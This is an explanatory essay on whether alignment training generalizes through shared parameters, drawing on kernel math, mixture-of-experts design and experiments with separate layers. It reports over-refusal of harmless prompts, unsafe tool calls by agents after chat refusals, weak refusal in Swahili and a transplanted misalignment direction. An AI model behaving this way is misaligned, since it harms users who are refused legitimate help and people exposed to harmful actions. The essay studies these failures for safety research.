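# Does alignment training need shared parameters in order to generalize?

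## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Alignment training is what developers give a language model after its initial training to make it honest, harmless and willing to refuse harmful requests. The examples cover a small part of what people later ask, so developers depend on *transfer*, a change in behaviour on kinds of input that the training did not include. A conventional language model runs every input through the same parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Many newer models send each piece of text through only a fraction of their parameters. Does alignment training transfer only because the same parameters process every input, and what happens to that transfer in models where they don't?

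Suppose developers train a model to refuse requests for help making a poison, using only English chats with no tool calls. One user then asks for the same help in Swahili. Another asks in English, but the model is now running as a software agent, which can call tools such as a search engine or an ordering system as well as write text. If the model refuses where it would have helped before this training, the change needs an explanation. Apart from randomness in how it picks words, a trained model is a fixed calculation. Its answer to the Swahili request can change only if the calculation uses a number that the English training altered, or if the model's input text has changed.

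This case is common because developers usually train and test safety behaviour in English first, according to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026). Results in other languages vary by model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models on 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages. Qwen2.5-7B refused 89.5% of the requests in English and 22.9% in Swahili, while Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% and 38.6%. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell much less, from 97.9% to 86.2%.

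*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by taking harmful requests that five models had refused in chat and giving the models matched versions with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the matched versions led to an unsafe tool call. The wording changed too, since the tool versions name particular tools. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) changed the language for models that already had a tool. The ten models tested agreed to fetch a web page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and for an average of 67.4% in six other languages. Outsiders do not know exactly what went into the alignment training of these models, so some of the Swahili refusals may be partly due to Swahili training examples.

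### How training changes a model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its *embeddings* turn each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an *attention* step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward network* processes each token by itself. These intermediate lists are the model's *activations*, and they vary with the input. The *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that the layers apply to the activations. They stay the same across inputs and change only with further training.

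Training compares the model's output with a target and computes a *loss*, which is high when the model gave the target a low probability. The gradient of the loss records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A *gradient step* then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss on the current examples, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A weight with no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero, so the step doesn't change it, except through adjustments such as the slight shrinking that many training recipes apply to all weights. So a step on an English example can change the Swahili answer only through weights that both use, and the size of the change depends on how similarly the two outputs respond to those weights.

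*Pretraining* takes a huge number of these steps on general text, with the actual next token as the target. The model learns both Swahili and English during pretraining, so it may already process them with some of the same internal mechanisms before alignment training begins. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the targets are good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and the training step makes high-reward answers more likely.

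Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI combined supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for GPT-5. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what counts as a safe output. In the supervised stage, the team gave a model the prompt and the specification, recorded its reasoning and answer, and removed unsafe answers with the help of a second model. They then trained on the remaining examples with the specification left out of the prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage, they multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an answer that scores zero on safety gets a combined score of zero however helpful it is.

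### Refusal, harmlessness and honesty

Refusal and harmlessness are separate targets, and a model can meet one while missing the other. *Refusal* means declining a request. *Harmlessness* means that what the model writes or does gives no real help towards harm. Yuan and colleagues show the difference with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. It supplied the full calculation when asked in neutral, technical wording how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but declined when asked for the same figures in blunter wording. Training on refusal had taught it to react to how a request sounds. GPT-5's training scored the output instead, which allows safe answers that aren't refusals.

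A model can also give a harmless answer because it failed to understand the request. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.2-3B fetched the web page for 64.2% of harmful requests in English and 98.0% in Swahili. But the share of its subsequent answers that were harmful fell from 40.0% in English to 10.8% in Swahili. Across the smaller models, the drop came mainly on requests the model had failed to understand. A low *harmful-response rate* (the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing) can hide this kind of failure if the scoring counts every useless answer as safe. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) partly avoids this problem by scoring stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", separately from harmful content. In the experiments in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), some models acting as agents refuse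 in their written text but still make the tool call in the same response.

*Honesty* concerns whether a model asserts what it takes to be true. It differs from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Honesty also differs from harmlessness. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the written policy that Anthropic uses in training, applies honesty only to the model's own sincere assertions and treats helping a user deceive somebody else as a matter of avoiding harm. Honesty applies to nearly everything the model says, while refusal is called for on only a small class of requests, so there is no strong reason to expect the two to generalize in the same way. Most of the evidence on transfer concerns refusal because it is the easiest to count.

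### How much two inputs share

In a *dense model*, every token passes through all the main weights. A Swahili request and an English one therefore share the whole network, though they may activate different parts of it.

A *mixture-of-experts model* replaces the feed-forward network in some or all layers with many parallel ones, the experts. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, set out the mechanism. A small router scores the experts for each token and picks the top few, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router:

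y = Σ p_e f_e(x), summed over the selected experts e

where x is the token's activation, f_e is expert e and p_e its weight. An expert outside the selection contributes nothing to the output, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) spells out, so the loss on that token gives it no gradient either. Some designs add a *shared expert* that every token passes through, which is there to capture common features while the routed experts specialise, in the account of *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Practice varies. In the survey by Tao and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b picks 4 of 128 experts per token and has no shared expert. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picks 6 of 384 and has one, and Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 and has two.

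All tokens in a mixture-of-experts model share the attention layers, the embeddings, the router and the output stage, which are a large part of what any one token uses. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives parameter counts for one such model with 31.7 billion parameters. Calculated from those counts, routed experts hold about 93% of all stored weights but only about 42% of the roughly 3.3 billion weights active for a given token. The other 58% or so are the same for every token, whichever experts the router selects.

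Requests also contain many tokens, and the router selects experts separately for each one. That model picks 6 of 128 experts per layer, so if it picked at random, a request of 100 tokens would use about 99% of the experts in every layer. Real routing depends on content and is less even, so modularity is a matter of degree, and the overlap between a Swahili request and an English one has to be measured for each model.

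*Memory layers* divide the weights more finely. Each holds a large table of trainable values and looks up a few entries for each token. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) say that a token reads between 0.0002% and 0.03% of the table. They replaced one of 22 feed-forward networks with a table of a million entries, then trained only the entries that new material used unusually heavily. They wanted to stop new learning from overwriting old learning, a problem they attribute to parameters that all tasks share. If they are right, the shared parameters that might carry a refusal from English into Swahili also let later training damage that refusal.

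Developers can instead keep a dense model fixed and train a separate *adapter*, a small set of added weights, for each task. LoRA is the common kind. Two tasks with their own adapters share all the original weights, which is more than two tokens share in a mixture-of-experts model, but they share no *updated* weights. Training on one task therefore doesn't affect the other, as long as each runs with the correct adapter. This means designs can't be ranked simply by how much they share, because the order depends on whether we count all weights or only updated ones. Fully separate models share neither kind.

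### Four senses of "shared"

The adapter case shows why the word needs care. Arguments about transfer use it for at least four things.

**Updated weights.** The training step changes a number that the other input also uses. This is the sense in the question itself.

Two inputs may share an **internal representation**, meaning that they produce similar activations. A request about poison can then register as harmful in two different languages. Shared parameters make this possible but don't guarantee it. Aziz and colleagues computed a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in ten well-resourced languages, then applied it to languages with much less training text. It still separated the two well, including in many cases where the model went on to answer the harmful request. So the representation transferred further than refusal did. *HARC* (2026) also reports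 that the directions for harmfulness and for refusal diverge in some layers. The model's picture of itself may be a broader shared representation. Askell and colleagues write that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is, though they present this as their current understanding, not an experimental result.

The same **training signal**, such as one reward model or one written policy, can be used to score answers in every language and format. Two separate models trained against the same policy could come to behave alike without sharing any weights. That is consistency, which may be all a developer wants, but it isn't transfer, because each model was trained on its own inputs.

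**Text at run time.** Developers can include the same instructions in every request, as Gupta and colleagues did with explicit safety reminders. Among requests that the model had refused in chat, the share that led to unsafe tool calls fell from 37% under a neutral prompt to 11% with the reminders for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B. For Mistral-7B it fell only from 25% to 23%. No weights changed in any of these runs. An experiment on shared parameters has to hold the prompt constant, or researchers may mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the weights.

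### Three claims to test

People who say that alignment generalizes "because the parameters are shared" may mean any of three things.

The strict claim that **sharing is necessary for transfer** is close to a truism when the prompt is held fixed, because an answer cannot change if nothing in its calculation has changed. The practical question is whether inputs must share *most* of the network or whether a small shared part, such as attention or the router, is enough. The mathematics of gradient steps is relevant to the strict claim, while modular designs that confine learning to chosen parts are relevant to the practical question, provided the researchers check what those parts still have in common.

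**Sharing is sufficient for transfer.** Dense models are a natural test of this claim because all their inputs use the same main weights. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested are dense, and two of them lost most of their refusals in Swahili. That counts against the claim even though the training data is uncertain, because if the data did include Swahili examples, the failure would be stronger evidence. The same uncertainty makes finished models poor evidence that transfer succeeded. To show success, researchers need a held-out condition, which is a task, language or format that they know was absent from training. For example, *Before Retrieval Begins* fine-tuned models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the data, and then tested whether the models would call tools for harmful requests of kinds absent from that fine-tuning. Measurements inside models help to explain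 failures by showing whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway.

Held-out conditions alone can't settle whether **more parameter sharing gives more transfer**, because every condition in such a study runs through the same network. Testing this claim requires experiments that vary the amount of sharing while keeping the data and the model's size as constant as possible. Comparing a finished dense model with a finished mixture-of-experts model isn't enough, because the two differ in too many other ways. Even counting shared weights may mislead. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that safety fine-tuning can improve a model's scores by changing which experts the router favours, while leaving some of the experts behind the unsafe answers uncorrected.

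## What the mathematics of training implies

Let x be a training input, such as a harmful request in English, and x' the input on which we test transfer, such as the same request in Swahili. If training has changed no parameter that the model uses on x', the probabilities of its possible answers to x' stay the same. The model applies the same operations to the same numbers, so it computes the same probabilities for the first token of its answer. Given the same first token, it computes the same probabilities for the second, and so on to the end. This holds for any loss, optimizer, model size and length of training.

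In a mixture-of-experts model, every token counts as using all of the router's weights, though it uses only a few experts. Suppose the router sends a Swahili token to experts 3 and 7. The weights that score expert 12 still took part in the calculation, because expert 12 would replace one of those two if training raised its score far enough.

Strictly speaking, alignment training does need shared parameters to generalize. Training on one input can change a model's behavior on another only if it alters at least one weight that both inputs use. This requirement is weak, and it rules out transfer only when developers freeze every parameter the two inputs share. In all other cases, the useful question is how much transfer to expect.

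### The size of the change

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how one training example changes a language model's predictions on another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, derives the formula in full. It is easiest to see with a single number, so let s(x) be the model's score for refusing input x. One gradient step on x moves the weights by

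Δθ = −η g(x) ∇s(x)

Here η is the learning rate. The gradient ∇s(x) lists how fast the score would rise with each weight. The error signal g(x) is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, and it is negative when the model ought to refuse more than it does. To find the effect on x', multiply the distance each weight moved by the sensitivity of s(x') to that weight, and add up the results:

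Δs(x') ≈ −η K(x', x) g(x)

K(x', x) = Σ (∂s(x')/∂θ_i) (∂s(x)/∂θ_i), summed over all weights i

K is the *neural tangent kernel*. Each term multiplies the two scores' sensitivities to one weight, so a weight contributes only if both scores respond to it. In a model with four weights, if the gradient is (2, 1, 0, 0) on x and (0, 0, 3, 1) on x', every product is zero, so K is zero and the step doesn't change the score on x'. If the gradient on x' is instead (1, 0, 3, 1), the first weight is shared and K is 2.

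A real model has a separate score for every token in its vocabulary, and Ren's version covers them all at once:

Δ log p(x') ≈ −η A(x') K(x', x) G(x)

K is now a table with a row and a column for each vocabulary token. G(x) is the model's predicted probabilities minus the target. If the model already gives the target refusal a probability of 0.99, G is small and the step barely changes the model's predictions on any input. The factor A(x') depends only on the current prediction for x' and converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, given that probabilities must sum to one. For instance, raising every token's score by the same amount changes no probability.

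Ren illustrates the formula with a network that recognises handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network gave a higher probability of "4" to an image of a 9, which looks similar, and hardly changed its prediction for a 0. K therefore works as a measure of similarity between inputs, specific to one model at one point in training.

The same analysis covers reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a version in which the model's own answers replace the fixed targets. K appears unchanged in this version, but each answer's contribution is multiplied by its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

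### An illustration with numbers

The numbers that follow are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a token's refusal score is a sum of adjustable numbers, one for each active part of the network, and that every part counts equally. Of the parts active on x, S are also active on x' and P are private to x. A training step raises all S + P numbers by the same amount. The score on x' rises through only S of them, so the share of the effect that transfers is

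S / (S + P)

In a dense model, P is zero and everything transfers. If a layer has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, and the router picks 8 of the routed experts at random for each token, two tokens share on average 8 × 8/256 = 0.25 routed experts. The transfer is then (1 + 0.25)/9, or about 14%. Without the shared expert, it would be about 3%. In a memory layer that reads 32 of 1,000,000 entries at random, two tokens share about 0.001 entries on average, and the transfer is about 0.003%.

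These figures exclude the attention layers and everything else outside the experts. In the 31.7-billion-parameter model described earlier, about 58% of the weights active on a token are used for every token, and the router picks 6 of 128 experts. If each active weight counted equally and developers trained all of them, the expected transfer would be about 60%.

The example also compares single tokens, while requests contain many. Suppose each request has 100 tokens, experts are chosen at random separately for each token, and the scores are summed over the tokens. The push each expert gets from a request is then proportional to the number of tokens it processes, and most experts process some tokens of both requests. If n_e and n'_e are the numbers of tokens that expert e handles in the two requests, the transfer is Σ n_e n'_e / Σ n_e². This is about 94% for the layer with a shared expert,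 76% for the layer without one, and still only about 0.3% for the memory layer. Sparse routing between experts may therefore block much less transfer between whole requests than the 14% figure suggests, while a very large memory table could block nearly all of it.

Real routers do not choose at random, so the measured numbers could be higher or lower than these. A router that groups tokens by language would reduce the overlap between English and Swahili, and one that groups them by topic would increase it. Some parts of the model also contribute more than others. If refusal depends on a small set of weights, only overlap within that set matters, and a count of all shared weights may give almost no information about it.

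### Why shared weights are not enough

Two inputs can use exactly the same weights and still have a K of zero. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradients (1, 1) on x and (1, −1) on x'. Training on x raises both weights equally, so their effects on x' cancel. If the gradient on x' is (−1, −0.5) instead, K is −1.5, and teaching the model to refuse x makes it less likely to refuse x'.

We should expect cancellation by default. Two random directions in a billion-dimensional space are almost exactly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.00003. If two requests strongly influence each other in a dense model, pretraining must have built something that makes their gradients line up. Ren describes joint work with Shangmin Guo and others that sorts pairs of training examples into three kinds. The examples in an interchangeable pair teach the model nearly the same thing, those in an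 orthogonal pair hardly affect each other, and in a contradictory pair, learning one example lowers the model's confidence on the other.

Gradients can also line up between prompts that developers want a model to treat differently. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to refusal training. They fine-tuned three dense models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then refused over 90% of harmful prompts, but all three also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes rose to about 10% during the early and middle part of training, before the model showed any such refusals. The team's estimates of K for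 the first token of the answer were high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, and stayed fairly stable throughout training.

Their remedy is evidence on whether sharing parameters is sufficient for transfer, because it reduced transfer while both kinds of prompt still ran through the whole network. Before the refusal training, they trained the model to give the two kinds of prompt different activations at a middle layer, with the later layers frozen. They prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, this lowers an upper bound on K. Models given this extra stage refused fewer harmless prompts after refusal training and kept the safety gains. One of the five over-refusal benchmarks had also supplied prompts for the extra stage, so the other four are a fairer test.

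### Forgetting comes from the same term

When later training damages an earlier behaviour, the damage also passes through K, and the formula has no separate term for it. A change on x' counts as transfer or forgetting depending on whether it was wanted.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of training on one task transferring to another and doing harm there. The researchers taught jigsaw puzzles to a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and that began at 0% on the puzzles. After 200 steps of supervised fine-tuning on bare answers, it solved 53% of them, but its accuracy at locating described objects in pictures fell from 88.8% to 6.1%. It often used the puzzle format for the older task, answering with a list of numbers instead of labelled coordinates. Reinforcement learning took 27,360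 steps to reach 66% on the puzzles and left accuracy on the older task at 88.4%.

Fine-tuning the original model on the reinforcement-trained model's correct answers, with their reasoning, brought it to 70% on the puzzles and kept 84.6% on the older task, so most of the difference came from the training data. Estimates of the size of K were much larger for answers alone than for answers with reasoning, in line with the formula. But reasoning written by GPT-4o caused more forgetting than the model's own reasoning (74.2% on the older task), even though its K was generally smaller. The direction of the influence also matters, and the size of K doesn't capture it.

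Zhang and colleagues also prove that influence is symmetric to first order. Training on u changes the log-probability of v by as much as training on v changes that of u, because both changes equal the learning rate times the product of the same two gradients. So if English refusal training strongly raises refusal in Swahili, later Swahili fine-tuning that weakens refusal should also strongly weaken it in English. Separate weights would protect the English behaviour, but they would also have prevented the original transfer. How well memory layers prevent forgetting in practice has to be tested by experiment.

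### How far the formula can be trusted

The formula is accurate for one small step, with an error that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, so the starting K can predict the total effect only if K stays constant. Theorists call training under this condition *lazy*, since the weights barely move and the internal representations stay the same. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), real networks often operate far from this limit, and K then changes during training in ways that suit the task.

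Fine-tuning is more likely to be lazy than pretraining, because the model starts out competent. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. It computed K once, from the pretrained weights, and used it to predict the answers without any fine-tuning. On 10 of the 14 tasks, the kernel came within 10% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy at both sample sizes. On 8 of the 14, training also behaved consistently as the kernel theory requires, by the fairly lenient standard that the linear approximation recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

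The kernel's success depended on wording the task as a blank that the pretrained model could fill in naturally. The kernel scored 88.3% and fine-tuning 89.0% at sorting film reviews by sentiment, with 16 examples per class. They scored 56.0% and 80.3% at sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a poor prompt forces the model to change more. By that reasoning, the formula should suit light safety fine-tuning of a model that can already write refusals, but be less reliable for long reinforcement learning that builds new behaviour.

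Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, bound the error for training with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. If t is the amount of training and λ the strength of the penalty, the gap between the real model and its linear approximation is at most proportional to

t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

This upper bound on the error stays near zero for short training and then grows roughly linearly. The actual error may be far smaller.

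Weaker forms of stability may be enough to predict which inputs influence each other. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model changes K's size but leaves its direction much the same. In Ren's digit experiments, the ranking of which digits most affected which others was fairly stable after about the first 30 passes through the data, even as K changed a lot.

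Most developers also use the optimizer Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. Early in training, as Malladi and colleagues explain, Adam moves each weight by about the same distance and uses the gradient only to set the direction. The kernel for x' and x then multiplies the gradient on x' by the *signs* of the gradient on x, so it is no longer symmetric. That might be one reason Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, found roughly symmetric influences in a small image network but mostly asymmetric ones in Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Disjoint weights still give a kernel of zero under Adam, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero.

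K remains zero throughout training if inputs use disjoint weights and the routing is fixed, but if they share weights and K is zero only because their gradients happen to cancel, it can become positive or negative as the representations change.

Malladi and colleagues also prove that, where the kernel theory holds, sufficiently large LoRA adapters leave K approximately unchanged. Training only a small set of added weights should therefore transfer between two inputs about as well as training the whole network, provided that both inputs run through the same adapter. A modular design that uses separate adapters for separate inputs removes this transfer.

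### Routes between separate modules

Suppose English requests go to expert A and Swahili requests to expert B, and the two experts share no weights. Training the model to refuse requests in English could still change its answers in Swahili in several ways.

One is **a trained shared layer upstream**, such as attention. Let U be the weights of that layer, and let a and b be the directions in its output that raise the refusal score in experts A and B. The scores are then a·(Ux) and b·(Ux'), and the part of K that comes from U is

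(a·b)(x·x')

Both factors must be large for much to transfer. The two requests must have similar representations when they enter the shared layer, and the two experts must respond to its output in similar ways. A clearer signal of harm from the shared layer will help expert B if B learned during pretraining to respond to such signals, but it won't help an expert whose output doesn't depend on them.

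**A shared output layer** turns the model's final activations into token scores. Tomihari separates this layer's contribution to K from that of the rest of the model, and finds that it equals the inner product of the two inputs' final activations. This is often large. The average cosine between activations from different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Tomihari also proves that, when these inner products are never negative, this part of an update favours the token just rewarded above all others, whatever the context. So a shared output layer could carry "I'm sorry" from expert A's inputs to expert B's, but it would also carry it to harmless requests unless earlier layers distinguished those from harmful ones.

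A separate safety classifier that reads every answer would avoid that problem. If it blocks a harmful Swahili answer, the system becomes safer with no change to expert B. But the shared weights are now the classifier's, and it needs to recognise harm in Swahili, so the question of whether training needs shared parameters to generalize applies to the classifier too.

**The router** can send inputs to modules that have already had the training. If English training changes it so that harmful Swahili tokens go to expert A instead of expert B, they reach weights already trained to refuse. This is a realistic possibility, because Liang and colleagues found that safety training can work by changing which experts the router tends to select. The first-order formula handles this badly because small changes in the router's scores don't affect the selection until one expert overtakes another, and then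 the output jumps. K can therefore miss the most important effect of router training. This kind of safety is also fragile, because expert B remains as harmful as before and a different wording might send tokens back to it.

**Training every module with the same signal** makes the modules consistent, but this isn't transfer, because expert B learns from its own inputs. It may still take little extra work. Developers could score expert B's Swahili answers with the reward model they used for English, and reinforcement learning needs Swahili prompts but no example answers in Swahili. However, the reward model must judge Swahili correctly, and that ability may itself have transferred from English.

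The last route is **text passed between modules**. Expert A, or a whole model in its place, could write a warning that becomes part of expert B's input, which would change B's answer without changing its weights. Matelsky and colleagues compared learning from text in the prompt with learning from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Phi-3 on invented facts of the form "an A is a B" and "all Bs have a C", one example at a time. This barely changed the probability it gave to "an A has a C". With the facts in the prompt, the model drew such conclusions much better, though it was oddly sensitive to word order. The comparison favors the prompt, because training on single examples is a far weaker intervention than a full fine-tuning run. It still shows that a model can draw a conclusion from text in its prompt that it fails to draw after a few gradient steps.

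Text is an exception to the exact statement only in a narrow sense. If a trained module reads the Swahili request and writes a warning about it, that module is part of how the system processes x'. If developers instead write one fixed warning for all requests, they have changed the prompt.

### What multi-task theory guarantees

The formula describes one step at a time. An older body of theory asks how many examples a learner needs when many tasks share part of a model. Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) considers a shared representation with a small separate predictor for each task. The number of examples sufficient for each task grows roughly as

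a + b/T

where a measures the complexity of one task's predictor, b the complexity of the shared representation, and T the number of tasks. As an illustration, let a be 100 and b be 1,000,000. A single task would need about a million examples, while a thousand tasks trained together would need about 1,100 each. The tasks split the cost of learning the representation between them.

*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2016) gives a similar result for the error that remains after training. The part of its bound that comes from learning the shared representation shrinks as the total number of examples across tasks grows, while the part that comes from each task's own predictor shrinks only with that task's examples. For a new task, the first part shrinks as the number of earlier tasks grows.

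These results are a good argument for sharing parameters, but they depend on conditions that alignment training often fails to meet. They assume that one representation suits all the tasks and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. Training a model to refuse in chat and then deploying it as an agent breaks the second assumption. The theory also assumes some training examples from the new task, whereas alignment researchers hope that refusal will work in Swahili without any Swahili examples. Because the results are upper bounds, they show that sharing can reduce the number of examples needed, but not that separate modules must do badly.

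### Generalizing by recombining modules

Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti argue in their survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) that separating a network into modules can help generalization. If each module learns one reusable skill, a system can handle a new situation by combining modules that have never been used together. For example, training 20 language modules and 10 task modules, 30 in total, covers 200 combinations of language and task. MAD-X, an earlier design by Pfeiffer and others, applies this idea by training a task adapter on English examples, then replacing the English language adapter with another language's when the model is in use.

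In alignment, a refusal module trained in English could run alongside a Swahili language module. Refusal would then transfer even though most of the trained weights differ between the two languages. This is a serious objection to the view that inputs must share most of the weights that training changes. It doesn't contradict the exact statement, because the refusal module processes both inputs, so its parameters are shared. With recombination, developers could in principle choose what to share, reusing the weights that carry refusal and keeping separate those whose changes would do damage.

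*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) used artificial data to test whether networks learn such a division by themselves. Each example contained some numbers and a label indicating which of several rules to apply. In the simplest version, each rule was a different weighted sum of two numbers. The modular systems had as many modules as there were rules, so a perfect division was possible, and the supply of fresh data was unlimited. The paper compared four designs: a single network, a modular system that learned its own routing from the whole input, one that learned its routing from the rule label alone, and one with the correct module for each rule fixed in advance.

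The system with fixed, correct routing did best overall. Its advantage was large when the data contained many rules and slight when there were only a few. Modular systems that learned their own routing beat the single network only slightly. They often failed to divide the work properly, and in one example a module was never active while another handled two rules.

Separate modules can therefore generalize well when somebody divides the work between them correctly, but ordinary training doesn't reliably find that division. The division was also much easier to define in these tests than it would be for alignment, because every example was labelled with its rule. A request for help with a poison has no label assigning it to the refusal module. The router has to recognise the harm in any language or format, and it has to learn to do so from training data with the same gaps.

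## Experiments that change how much of the network is shared

Mittal and colleagues used artificial data. Other teams have worked with real language models and changed how much of the network different inputs share, which comes closer to a direct test of whether transfer depends on sharing. These teams taught models language tasks, facts or bad behaviour. None taught a model to refuse or to be honest and then measured how far the behaviour spread, so their results apply to alignment training only by analogy.

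### Giving each language its own layers

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained small eight-layer models to fill in missing words in text from two languages, pairing English with French, Russian or Chinese. In the standard version, the two languages shared the whole network. In other versions, each language had its own copy of the bottom three or six layers, its own embeddings, or both. Models with separate embeddings also had separate output layers for predicting words, because the embeddings and output layer in these models use the same table of numbers.

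The team then trained each model on a task in English and tested it in the other language. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. The other two tasks were finding names in a text and working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Each cell below gives the scores for French, Russian and Chinese, in that order.

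| Separate for each language | Inference (accuracy, %) | Names (F1 score) | Grammar (% of words correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.6 / 68.7 / 68.3 | 79.8 / 60.9 / 63.6 | 73.2 / 56.6 / 28.8 |
| Embeddings | 72.7 / 63.6 / 60.8 | 75.5 / 57.5 / 59.0 | 71.7 / 54.0 / 27.5 |
| Layers 1–3 | 72.4 / 65.0 / 63.1 | 74.0 / 53.3 / 60.8 | 69.7 / 54.1 / 26.4 |
| Embeddings and layers 1–3 | 69.2 / 61.7 / 56.4 | 73.8 / 46.8 / 53.5 | 68.2 / 53.6 / 23.9 |
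| Layers 1–6 | 61.9 / 43.6 / 37.4 | 61.2 / 23.7 / 3.1 | 61.7 / 31.6 / 12.0 |
| Embeddings and layers 1–6 | 51.6 / 35.8 / 34.4 | 56.5 / 5.4 / 1.0 | 50.9 / 6.4 / 1.5 |

Transfer still worked when each language had its own embeddings and bottom three layers, though inference accuracy fell by 7.8 points on average. When each language had its own embeddings and bottom six layers, accuracy fell by 29.6 points. Wu and colleagues call this random performance, which is right for Russian and Chinese, but French still scored 51.6% on inference and 56.5 on names. Two shared layers were therefore enough for substantial transfer between closely related languages.

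Other changes mattered much less. Removing all shared vocabulary, by marking every word with its language, lowered average inference accuracy by 1.1 points. Pretraining the second language on general web text instead of Wikipedia lowered it by 1.4.

The experiment is also good evidence that sharing parameters is not enough. During the English training, the team froze the language-specific layers and updated only the shared ones. Chinese sentences also used every weight that changed, but transfer to Chinese failed. It probably failed because six separate layers had already processed the sentences, so English and Chinese reached the shared layers in different forms. Similarly, refusal training in a model's top layers would do little for Swahili if Swahili requests reached those layers in a form they couldn't use.

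Two features of the design make it hard to say how much parameter sharing is needed for transfer. The team always separated layers from the bottom up, so the results don't distinguish the number of shared layers from their position. Layers 4 to 6 might matter more than the others. The models with six separate layers also had only two layers left to train on the English task, compared with eight in the standard model. Some of the drop may have occurred because those models learned the task less well, though the French scores show that they had learned a fair amount.

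### Similar representations in separate models

The same paper includes a test with no shared pretraining. The team trained one model per language and matched up words in 10,000 pairs of translated sentences. They then found the rotation (or reflection) that brings another model's activations for these words as close as possible to the English model's. Next, they trained new layers for the names and grammar tasks on top of the English model. To process a Chinese sentence, they ran it through the lower layers of the Chinese model, applied the rotation and passed the result to the new layers.

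This worked reasonably well, and best with activations from the models' middle layers. It usually did worse than a bilingual model, especially at finding names, but better on French grammar. So two networks that share no weights can develop representations that differ mostly by a rotation.

This transfer still involved shared weights, because the new task layers processed both languages. Everything below those layers was separate, which suggests that the shared part can be small if it receives similar inputs. Developers might be able to train one refusal module on an English model and connect it to a Swahili model through a rotation, but they would need translated sentences to compute the rotation, and Wu and colleagues tested only language tasks.

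There is some related evidence that bad behaviour can move between models. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied *emergent misalignment*, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow kind. They took a direction linked to it in one model's activations and transplanted it into another model that shared only pretraining with the first. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The effect was small, and the models were less separate than Wu and colleagues' because they started from the same pretrained weights.

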